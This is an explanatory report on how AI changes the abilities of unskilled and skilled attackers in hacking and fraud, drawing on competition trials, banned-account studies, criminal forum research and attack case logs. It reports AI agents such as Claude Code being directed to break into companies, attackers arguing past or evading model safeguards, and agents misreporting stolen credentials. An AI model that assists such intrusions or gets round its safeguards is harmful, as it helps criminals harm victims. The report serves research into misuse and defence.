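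| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

AI seems to have helped ordinary teams solve more and the best teams work faster. Speed makes an attacker more capable, since a professional who needs a quarter of the time can attack four times as many targets. The best teams also had less room to solve more, since the top human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the top team with AI solved 32.

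The teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, and the comparison has two other weaknesses. The top 5% of the 120 AI teams is only six teams. The 3.2 in the first row also partly reflects the teams that solved nothing, which made up just over half of the human-only teams but about a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without. That ratio of 1.7 is the same as for the elite teams, so on this measure there is little sign that AI narrows the gap between ordinary and elite teams.

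In the university competition, the highest scorers knew a lot about both hacking and AI. They told the assistant what they suspected and passed on observations it could not have made, which steered it towards workable approaches. People with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less.

Skill with AI also made up for some missing knowledge of hacking. Among people who knew little about hacking but had often used AI for it, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved at most one challenge. But Tang and colleagues measured experience with AI by how many security challenges a person had solved with it, so the "AI experts" had also done some hacking. Everyone in the study had the assistant, so the results cannot show who gained most from using it.

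Determined beginners could do well. One competitor with no background in any of the subjects kept asking the assistant to explain things and solved several challenges, coming second among people with no experience. The competitor later said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, outperformed nine of the ten professionals, according to a summary by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. A beginner running ARTEMIS would therefore have started above the level of most of the professionals working alone.

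But the agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with programs that require a graphical interface. A professional can tell real weaknesses from false alarms, while a beginner who acts on all of them gives defenders more chances to notice the attack. Lin and colleagues tested people and agents separately, so they did not measure how well the ten professionals would have done with ARTEMIS.

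No published trial appears to have compared how professional hackers and novices perform with and without the same 2026 agents. AISI did not measure how much the models that solved Zero Energy would help a human attacker, though it expects that a person steering the agent could improve the results.

Skilled steering could help an agent a lot against a defended target. Suppose an attack must get past three defences, and an agent working alone has a 50% chance at each. A beginner who leaves everything to the agent succeeds 12.5% of the time. If a professional's guidance raises the chance at each defence to 80%, the same agent succeeds 51% of the time. Against a target with no defences, both the beginner and the professional would succeed. Agents could therefore make beginners nearly equal to professionals against neglected systems, but professionals could keep a wide lead against the banks,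 power companies and government networks where an attack could do the most harm.

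## Who has gained most from AI in real cybercrime?

Skilled criminals have probably gained most from AI so far, mainly because it saves them work. But since early 2026, AI agents have also let some people with little skill break into organisations they could not have broken into alone. Most of these organisations were badly protected, and researchers have found little sign that the attackers made money.

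The two largest studies of the question seem to disagree. Anthropic examined accounts it had banned and found people using AI in increasingly dangerous ways, with little difference between skilled and unskilled users. University researchers read criminal forums and found that AI mostly helped people who could already program.

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a network they had already entered.

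Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for how threatening the person seemed, how much Claude contributed to the harm, and how much damage the person did or could have done. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. The team added them because they also wanted to catch people who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how much an account should worry defenders, not how likely its owner was to succeed.

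The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average rise of about 0.6 standard deviations would account for the whole change, because many accounts would have been close to the medium-risk threshold. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scoring method may also explain some of it, since Claude's contribution counts towards the score and Claude became more capable during the year.

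The use of Claude to find accounts inside a network also rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or access) fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues also saw more people of low and middling skill using Claude during live break-ins. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is helping unskilled attackers, but they give no figures for it.

In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), people's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill explained about 8% of the variation. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic attributes this to AI's ability to now do technical work for people.

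That is plausible, but Anthropic did not measure whether skill used to matter more, so these figures cannot show that AI weakened the link. A count of techniques also doesn't show how well anyone used them. Anthropic had to judge people's skill from limited information, and mistakes in those judgements could have made a strong link look weak. The study also can't measure uplift, because nobody knows what these people could have done without Claude.

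### What criminals told each other

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for words related to AI. They found 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers read about 3,200 of these. They drew 600 at random, half of them by topic, and an AI model picked the other 2,600 as likely to concern AI-assisted programming or hacking.

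People who could already program found AI useful, mostly for ordinary jobs such as fixing errors. Many warned that users need to know enough to notice when the AI's code is wrong. Beginners got little from it and did better with ready-made attack scripts. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw, and no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with chatbots that sellers advertised for crime. The apparent developers of one such chatbot admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of an ordinary one.

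Hughes and colleagues explain this by how cybercrime developed as a business. In the 1980s, hackers mostly built their own tools. As their communities grew in the 1990s, beginners started by using tools that others had written. Sellers then found that customers needed a lot of help to run the tools, and that running the tools for them was more profitable. In this system, called cybercrime as a service, a criminal can rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or pay a specialist who has already broken into a company.

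A beginner could therefore buy much of what AI now offers. An AI that writes a mediocre attack program adds little for someone who can already get tested scripts and rent services that need little skill. The controlled hacking trials did not let the comparison group hire criminal services, so they may overstate how much AI helps people willing to pay for such services.

Programming also matters less to these businesses than it might seem, because much of the work is running servers, finding customers, collecting money and avoiding bans. AI made more difference to crimes that already depended on large amounts of automated content, such as spam websites and fake social media accounts.

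Forum posts are an incomplete record, because people who do well with AI may keep quiet about it and closed groups don't post on open forums. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were making a big difference, somebody would be selling the resulting tools or guides, as forum users usually do with things that work. This argument is good for tools that take skill to build but weaker for agents. When forum users asked for some kinds of automated tool, others told them to use the AI companies' own products. That leaves little to resell except accounts for those products, and the researchers found an active trade in them.

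### Why both studies could be right

Each study covers only some criminals. Anthropic's study covers people who used Claude and got caught, and only the accounts it had enough detail to analyse. It mostly misses people who tried AI and gave up, or never needed it, so it does not show that two-thirds of cybercriminals use AI to write malware. The forums include many of the people Anthropic's study misses, but they probably miss attackers who work alone or in private groups.

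The studies also agree more than they seem to about what criminals use AI for. Guru and colleagues' malware category is broad, with examples that include custom scripts and software that manages many accounts automatically. Forum users were doing similar work with AI. In both studies, people used AI much more to prepare than to make decisions inside a victim's network.

Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The main forum sample ended in December 2025, just before agents became popular among criminals, while Anthropic's data ran until March 2026. Forum posts can also lag behind what the most advanced criminals do. In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortion campaign in which Claude Code helped decide how to enter networks and which data to steal. Yet in the forum posts up to December, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal operations.

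They later extended the study to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 discussions. Since January, forum users had adopted Claude in large numbers, but still mainly for ordinary programming. Beginners complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. An AI model had picked 548 of the 575 by looking for discussions of AI-assisted programming and hacking, so if beginners were having success, the sample should have been unusually likely to show it. This is fairly strong evidence that most beginners on these forums were not gaining much by mid-2026.

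The forum sample is weaker evidence about a small minority. If one discussion in 500 came from a beginner who had broken into a company with an AI agent, the sample would contain about one such discussion on average. These beginners could be very rare on forums and still number in the hundreds.

### What unskilled attackers have done

The best-documented case comes from *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS found that a Russian-speaking person or small group had got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium, but the attacker used AI to plan the attacks and write a range of software that would normally suggest a well-funded team of developers.

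The attacker used weak passwords to get into devices exposed to the internet, without exploiting any flaws in the devices themselves. In several organisations the attacker then stole the full database of staff credentials. But almost everything beyond the simplest methods failed. The attacker could not work out why an attack had gone wrong or adapt when a network differed from the AI's plan, so they moved on to easier targets. In their notes, the attacker described one victim's most important systems as well protected.

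A second attacker seems to have known even less. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 sessions that researchers at OALABS recovered from a compromised server. The attacker broke into at least 14 companies. He often gave only vague instructions, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data.

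Nothing in the logs shows that he made money from this. The agents estimated what the stolen data was worth and eventually suggested ways to profit from it, but they also refused most often at this stage. He was also careless, asking Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name and where he had studied, and later confirming his home internet address to it.

In the third case, an unskilled attacker got stuck. Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied logs that attackers had left behind. One of them wanted to flood websites with traffic. He did not seem to understand programming, but AI built him a working system, and he appeared to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. When the software needed fixing, the model flagged his requests as suspicious and repeatedly objected. He could not make the repairs himself, so he had to keep arguing with it.

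These three people did more than they could plausibly have done alone, although some might have bought similar help from other criminals. The public record probably overrepresents people like them. Researchers learned about the first two because one left his files on an open server and the other copied his agents onto a machine whose owner noticed. Competent criminals make such mistakes less often, so their use of AI is harder to see.

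The same bias may explain why researchers disagree about how well safeguards work. Forum users complained from late 2024 that ways around them rarely worked for more than a week, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards put many people off. But Cisco Talos found that safeguards gave little protection, and in the 14-company case Claude recorded only nine policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Logs of successful attacks cover only people who got past the safeguards, while the forums also include people who gave up.

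### Agents that need only a goal

By autumn 2026, some criminals were giving AI agents little more than a goal. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes research by the consultancy NorForge on people using an open-source hacking agent. Some of their instructions were as crude as "fetch credit cards", and the agent did find some. It failed about 90% of the time. Each target cost $4.17 to attack, and each success cost about $50.

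A person who failed eleven times out of twelve would waste a lot of work, but an agent can make all twelve attempts for the price of a meal out. The failure rate matters much more to an attacker who wants to get into one particular company, because that company may well be one of the eleven where the attack fails.

Mousicos (2026), in *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals*, reports similar findings by the security company Check Point. In one campaign, agents worked on 292 targets without instructions after the initial setup. The agents still made many mistakes, and the experts quoted thought good basic security was enough to keep companies safe for now. Their view fits the attacks Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen since September, which exploited no new weaknesses.

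Targets may also be getting easier. Ben Collier, one of the researchers in the forum study, told the University of Edinburgh that a more pressing danger is businesses and ordinary people using poorly secured AI systems, which even unskilled criminals can easily attack. This would lower the skill needed for an attack even if the criminals never used AI.

### What skilled criminals get from the same tools

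Cisco Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they get out of AI. Unskilled people built things that worked but could not improve them. Skilled people built effective systems for breaking into networks, or found series of previously unknown flaws to report or sell. This agrees with the forum study, which used a different kind of evidence. However, Cisco Talos based its judgement on reading cases and did not measure what either group could do without AI.

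Understanding the task was sometimes more useful than knowing how to program. One person whose logs Cisco Talos studied ran a bulk email operation and knew a lot about how email providers block unwanted messages, but little about software. He left almost all the building and repairs to AI. He often noticed when its figures could not be right, such as a report that all 2,050 emails had arrived, and told it to find the fault. Even so, an important part of the system that proves where an email came from never worked during the period the logs cover. Anthropic's study of ordinary coding sessions likewise found that understanding the problem mattered more than being able to program.

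AI mainly saves time for more capable criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

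Claims Journal (2026) reports that an exposed server belonging to the ransomware gang Aur0ra held 28 chat sessions with an agent in the coding tool Cursor. The gang got the agent to carry out hundreds of malicious operations. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* interprets the case as experienced criminals using agents to remove slow manual steps. Another attacker, described by the security research group Unit 42, had an agent search for targets and start attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work.

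Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from its cases, arguing that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that AI now runs live break-ins and that this practice has spread from states to ordinary criminals. Both companies have seen real attacks that support this, including some by state hacking groups. But Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks. Their evidence shows what some individuals can now do, but not how many are doing it.

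### Labour, cashing out and arrest

Lack of skill was never the only limit on cybercrime. In Sanabria's example, the 2016 Uber breach, two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords on companies' private code repositories. It found more than 100,000 that worked. The pair ranked the organisations by the popularity of their websites, and Uber came top. By Sanabria's account, they had time to use only one set of credentials besides Uber's before their arrest, so more than 99.99% went unused.

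These criminals had enough skill, or could hire it, but they lacked time. If each set of credentials took half a day to exploit, one person would need about 200 working years to try 100,000 sets. At $4.17 a target, agents could try them all for about $417,000. Many of the credentials presumably led to nothing worth stealing, but a criminal would no longer have to guess which ones to try first.

Later attackers have got through much more of their target lists. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an operation that compromised more than 900 organisations with the help of Claude Code. Not all of that scale is due to AI, because criminals could already attack many targets at once with ordinary scripts. But scripts work badly when every victim's network is different, and an agent can replace a person in those cases.

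Cheap labour from AI helps attackers at every skill level, but professionals can use more of it because they know how to attack a company and which companies are worth attacking. A novice may waste most of the extra hours that a professional could put to use.

More break-ins don't always mean more profit, because someone still has to sort the stolen data, find a buyer or negotiate with the victim, and move the money without getting caught. In the table's example, which uses invented numbers, AI agents increase a gang's break-ins tenfold and give a novice 400 attempts, of which one in twelve succeeds, but neither can extort more victims than before.

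| | Break-ins a year without AI | Break-ins a year with AI | Most victims they can extort | Extortions without AI | Extortions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang | 20 | 200 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Novice | 0 | 33 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Break-ins rise from 20 to 233, but extortions rise only from 20 to 32. If AI then tripled the number of victims each attacker could handle, the gang would extort 90 and the novice 6. Most of the extra extortions would come from the gang, even though the novice could not have broken into anything without AI. Victims of break-ins who were not extorted would still have lost their data.

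Hughes and colleagues found signs of this limit in practice. In 2026, forum users often announced that they had finished software with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Some supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual work. As more people use the same tools, they compete for the same customers and victims, which lowers what each can earn.

Fear of arrest is another limit, and AI could either strengthen or weaken it. A criminal who uses a company's chatbot gives that company a record of the crime, and Hughes and colleagues point out that the police could use chatbots for surveillance. A criminal can avoid this by running an open-weight model privately, but agents keep detailed logs on the machines they run on, as the man who broke into 14 companies discovered. AI may also lead people into crimes before they know enough about how criminals get caught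 to fear arrest.

Training may also restrain people from misusing their skills. Bruce Schneier argues in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security) that doctors and engineers rarely use their knowledge to kill because their long training also teaches them a moral code, which people who get the same ability from AI may lack. Training probably restrains hackers less, since many criminals learned their skills from other criminals.

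AI could also add to the number of skilled criminals by putting programmers out of work. Forum users reported that freelance jobs were becoming scarce, and the researchers suggest that losing legitimate work could push them and others towards cybercrime. These recruits would already know how to program, and the forum study found that people with that skill got the most out of AI.

Only attackers who want money need to cash out. Someone who wants to destroy a company's systems does not need a buyer or a way to move funds, and may not care about arrest. Their main obstacles are skill and labour, and AI can now supply some of both.

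## Who has gained most from AI in fraud?

AI has probably narrowed the gap between beginners and experts more in fraud than in hacking or biology, but organised groups seem to have collected most of the money. A beginner can now get a chatbot to write a message that works about as well as a professional's. But turning a reply into money still takes fake investment sites, people who can persuade victims to pay and ways to launder the proceeds, all of which large scam operations already had.

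Fraud is a likely area for AI to narrow the gap between unskilled and expert attackers because it requires no laboratory or software flaw. Fluent writing, skill at impersonation and patience used to be scarce. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* explains how this limited investment and romance scams. A trained person had to talk to each victim for weeks in the victim's own language, so a gang could target only a limited number of people at once. Criminals automated mass emails long before chatbots existed, but Malloy and Bissyande (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, argue that AI differs from older tools because non-experts can use it so easily.

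### AI against expert fraudsters

Most experiments have tested spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 people to receive one of four kinds of email. Ordinary spam got 12% of recipients to click its link. Emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got 54%, and AI emails that a person had helped with got 56%.

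With about 25 people in each group, the true click rates for experts and AI could easily differ by 20 points in either direction. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI researched each person and wrote to them individually, according to an earlier report on the trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024).

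In a much larger trial, emails written by an expert did clearly better than emails written by AI. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. An expert spent five minutes researching and two minutes writing to each of 100 randomly chosen people, and 24% clicked. AI wrote personalised emails to another 3,310 people using the same kind of public information, and 10% clicked. Of the people sent generic emails, 3.9% clicked.

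Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect of personalisation. Most of the generic emails went to staff who had no information about them online and were less likely to click. Among staff with information online, about 6% clicked on generic emails, so personalisation raised the rate by a factor of about 1.7. On the other hand, the team used small models that could run on a single graphics processor, and better models would probably have drawn more clicks. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming.

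The expert's lead matters less once time and money count. At seven minutes per email, the expert could write about 69 emails in an eight-hour day and get about 17 clicks. The AI system took 45 seconds and cost about 3 cents per email, so it could write 640 in a day and get 64 clicks for about $20. An attacker who will take money from anybody should therefore prefer the AI, though the expert is still the better choice for fooling one particular executive.

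Researchers built and ran the AI systems in both trials, so neither trial shows what a beginner could do with AI. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) probably comes closest to a beginner's situation, because it used standard emails without research on each recipient. Among about 9,000 university employees, AI-written emails worked as well as those by communications professionals. A beginner could plausibly get an email like that from a chatbot.

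Personal details help a phishing email only if they are right. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 US workers judge AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%, so the most detailed emails had about twice the odds of the least detailed. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers don't predict real click rates. The most detailed emails named a colleague and a shared project. A gang with stolen company data is more likely to get those details right than a beginner using a search engine.

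AI also helps with voice impersonation. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to the openings of scam calls and did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. The clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, and listeners might notice more in a real conversation.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, a scam that takes patience because the scammer befriends someone over weeks before steering them into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten of them (46%), and the human partners persuaded about four (18%). The volunteers also trusted the AI more.

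The human partners had only six hours of training, so the AI beat beginners rather than experienced scammers. This suggests that a beginner would do better by handing the conversation to AI. But the AI ran on custom software that made it text like a person, which a beginner would have to build or buy. The partners also recommended different apps, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out.

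### Who collects the money?

Scam operations were using unskilled people long before chatbots. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds in South-East Asia. Most were low-level workers, and many had been trafficked. New workers received training and scripts to copy and paste. Once a victim trusted them, they had to pass the victim to a senior colleague, who took the money. In one company of about 300 people, 87% worked only on the stage before this handover.

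All 34 people the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper, which may have changed as AI prices have fallen. But they also considered the final stage of a scam too important to leave to AI, since one mistake could waste weeks of work.

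A lone offender with AI can therefore replace most of the 261 people in that company who chat with victims, but still lacks the 39 who manage the operation, take the money and launder it. The offender can buy some of what these people provide. A former compound worker said a copy of a fake investment website cost little more than $200, and UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, finds that syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools to other criminals. These sales could bring more beginners into fraud and give the syndicates a share of the beginners' earnings.

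Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, has compared scam operations with and without payment links to AI suppliers. Those with links took an average of $3.2 million and those without took $719,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. INTERPOL (2026) describes AI-enhanced fraud as 4.5 times more profitable, which is the same ratio, but Chainalysis measured revenue, not profit. Operations that were already large may also be more likely to buy AI, so AI may account for only part of the difference.

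The Next Web also reports that the AI-linked operations made 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. If both kinds ran for similar lengths of time, the AI-linked operations made nine times as many transfers for 4.5 times the revenue, so their average transfer was about half as large. AI may therefore have helped them reach more victims without taking more money from each one.

Official figures also point towards organised groups. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints about internet crime, records $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, about a third of all reported losses. The FBI attributes this fraud largely to organised enterprises in South-East Asia that use forced labour. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) reports that a Chinese criminal network is behind most of the fake toll demands that Americans receive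 by text.

These sources could easily miss growth among lone offenders, because victims rarely know who defrauded them and investigators have more reason to pursue a network than an individual. A lone offender who previously couldn't write in a victim's language may have gained proportionally more than any syndicate, even if syndicates took far more money.

### How much fraud involves AI?

The FBI counted AI-related losses separately for the first time in 2025.

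| Type of fraud | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

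In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send them money. Scammers can clone a voice for calls in which they pose as a relative in distress, but such calls accounted for only about $5 million.

The true share is probably higher than 4.3%, because many victims don't realise that a scammer used AI. But some complaints may mention AI only because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading program, and some victims may wrongly suspect AI. The average loss in AI-related complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. Most of that gap exists because investment scams, which cost victims more than most other scams, make up a larger share of AI-related complaints than of all complaints. Among investment scams, the average loss was $145,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $119,000 overall.

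Larger fraud totals are little help in measuring AI's role. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received reports of about $16 billion in fraud losses in 2025, up about 25%, but does not say how much involved AI. One of its officials partly attributed the rise to more people losing $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FTC also collects reports from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's would probably count some losses twice.

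The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of losses to AI-enabled fraud. Its total and its AI figure are both about seven times the FBI's, so the AI figure appears to be the FBI's $893 million scaled up for under-reporting. INTERPOL cites global losses of $442 billion, but calls this "one estimate" and warns that many victims never report their losses, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. Investment Executive reports that Chainalysis projected its $17 billion figure for cryptocurrency scams from the $14 billion it had traced by then.

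The FBI released its 2025 figures in April 2026, so comparable figures for 2026 are months away. INTERPOL expects fraud to grow significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is becoming easier to get and the barriers to entry are low, according to Gulf News' *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025*.

### Fraud as a guide to catastrophe

Fraud shows how quickly unskilled people take up AI when it is profitable. Within about two years of ChatGPT's release, workers with no background in fraud or computing were using it every day to deceive people in languages they didn't speak. Their managers trained them and gave them instructions that worked. Unskilled people may likewise adopt AI for other crimes sooner if someone skilled makes it easy for them to use.

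Beginners can practise fraud far more cheaply than they can practise making a weapon. At Czybik's prices, a scammer could send about 7,700 emails for about $230, which would give them a good chance of finding out whether a new email gets 12% of people to click instead of 10%. The Active Site trial, which studied laboratory work, cost $1.9 million.

Scammers can also fail most of the time and still succeed. If one in ten recipients clicks on an email, a scammer who sends it to 1,000 people gets 100 clicks, and each failure costs 3 cents. An attacker who spends a year on a single attempt with the same chance of success will probably get nothing, and may be injured or arrested. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting scammers.

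A fraudster who lacks a skill can offer a share of the proceeds to someone who has it, but a person planning mass murder usually has no proceeds to share and would have to find a specialist willing to take part. Money can still buy equipment and some kinds of help, and INTERPOL reports that terrorist groups in parts of Africa already fund themselves partly through fraud.

Safeguards should also work better against weapons than against fraud. Most of a romance-baiting scam is friendly conversation, and the three content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested detected none of it. A request for help with a weapon is usually easier to recognise, so the filters' failure to detect fraud is weak evidence that they would miss weapons requests too.

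Harm from fraud also adds up differently from harm from mass-casualty attacks. Losses reported to the FBI totaled $20.9 billion across about a million complaints, an average of about $20,700 each. That total depends on how well fraudsters do on average, and hardly at all on whether any one beginner becomes very good. But a single beginner who became good enough to carry out a mass-casualty attack could do enormous harm, even if AI had helped no other beginners.

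## Do states and well-resourced defenders gain more than unskilled attackers?

States and large organisations probably gain more from AI than unskilled attackers do, because they can get stronger models, run them more often and check the results. This advantage is partly temporary, since open-weight models reach the same level of hacking ability about half a year later. A defender who improves more than the attackers can also still become easier to break into. The evidence comes from how companies release their models, tests of those models and records of attacks.

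### What money and standing buy

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking, biology and chemistry. The requests they detect go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 came without the limits on hacking. Both versions cost the same, so access to Mythos 5 depended on having a legitimate role that Anthropic was willing to trust.

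The two versions behave identically for most purposes, since Fable answered everything itself in more than 95% of sessions, but they differ greatly in hacking. Fable made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, although the testers did not try to evade the classifiers and set Fable to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. An ordinary attacker would get whatever help Opus was willing to give, so the tests overstate the gap between that attacker and a vetted user.

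Vetted defenders also got access earlier. According to TechSpot, about 150 organisations received a preview of Mythos in April and reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted hacking models only to vetted researchers, governments and companies.

Defenders' access can also depend on their nationality. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that after Fable's release, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, so foreign defenders lost access along with foreign attackers. The department later lifted the restrictions. SecureBio considers the early access for defenders a success, but says it was improvised and worked only because one company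 chose to act responsibly. Anthropic has since expanded the programmes through which security and life science organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

Money matters most when an attack needs many attempts. One run of GPT-6.2 Astra against AISI's simulated company cost $168. If a run against a harder target succeeded 1% of the time at the same price, an attacker who could afford ten runs ($1,680) would have about a 10% chance of getting in at least once, and one who could afford 300 (about $50,000) would have a 95% chance. This assumes the runs are independent and failures don't alert anyone. Defenders have an advantage here because they can attack their own network as often as they like without having to hide.

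Large organisations also have private data. A software company can give the model its own source code and network plans, which an outsider would have to steal. In one of Anthropic's tests, models predicted the properties of unpublished gene-therapy candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. An outsider could not have checked those predictions without doing the experiments.

Skilled staff also get more from the models, although their help may be less necessary. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. But with the right software tools and no human help, the model also matched or beat skilled operators. Nine of the 14 protein targets in that study yielded strong candidates, which the company still had to investigate. If a model can do the design alone, much of an organisation's remaining advantage is its ability to test the results.

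### A state-backed campaign run by AI agents

The best-documented state campaign dates from autumn 2025. Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The group breached a few of its targets. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so people still had to check its results. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI.

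The state-backed group used a commercial coding agent, as did the careless attacker who broke into 14 companies. The group's advantages more likely lay in choosing targets, judging results and being able to use what it stole without having to sell it.

AI may have increased the group's output more than its ability. State hackers could already break into companies and governments. If AI really did 80–90% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, though checking false results would reduce that gain. The lone attacker, by contrast, probably could not have carried out his break-ins without AI.

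Booz Allen also mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. The consultancy, which argues that the US should build a commanding lead in AI hacking and defence, gives few details of the attacks. Its account supports the view that states are using agents, but offers little evidence of how much the agents helped the attackers.

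### Which attackers could do more harm with AI?

The most systematic attempt to compare attackers at different levels is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025). It models the risk from nine kinds of attack, with attackers at different levels of a scale that runs from amateur attempts to top-priority operations by states. For each kind of attack, it estimates the expected damage per year by multiplying four numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.

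The researchers first estimated these numbers for attackers who made little or no use of AI. They then estimated how the numbers would change as AI improved on two sets of hacking tests, and ran simulations that carried the uncertainty in each estimate through to the total. AI available at the time increased the expected harm in seven of the nine models, and AI that could reliably pass every test increased it further. There was no consistent pattern by skill, as AI added more harm through low-level attackers in some cases and through high-level ones in others.

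An example with invented numbers shows why the pattern could vary.

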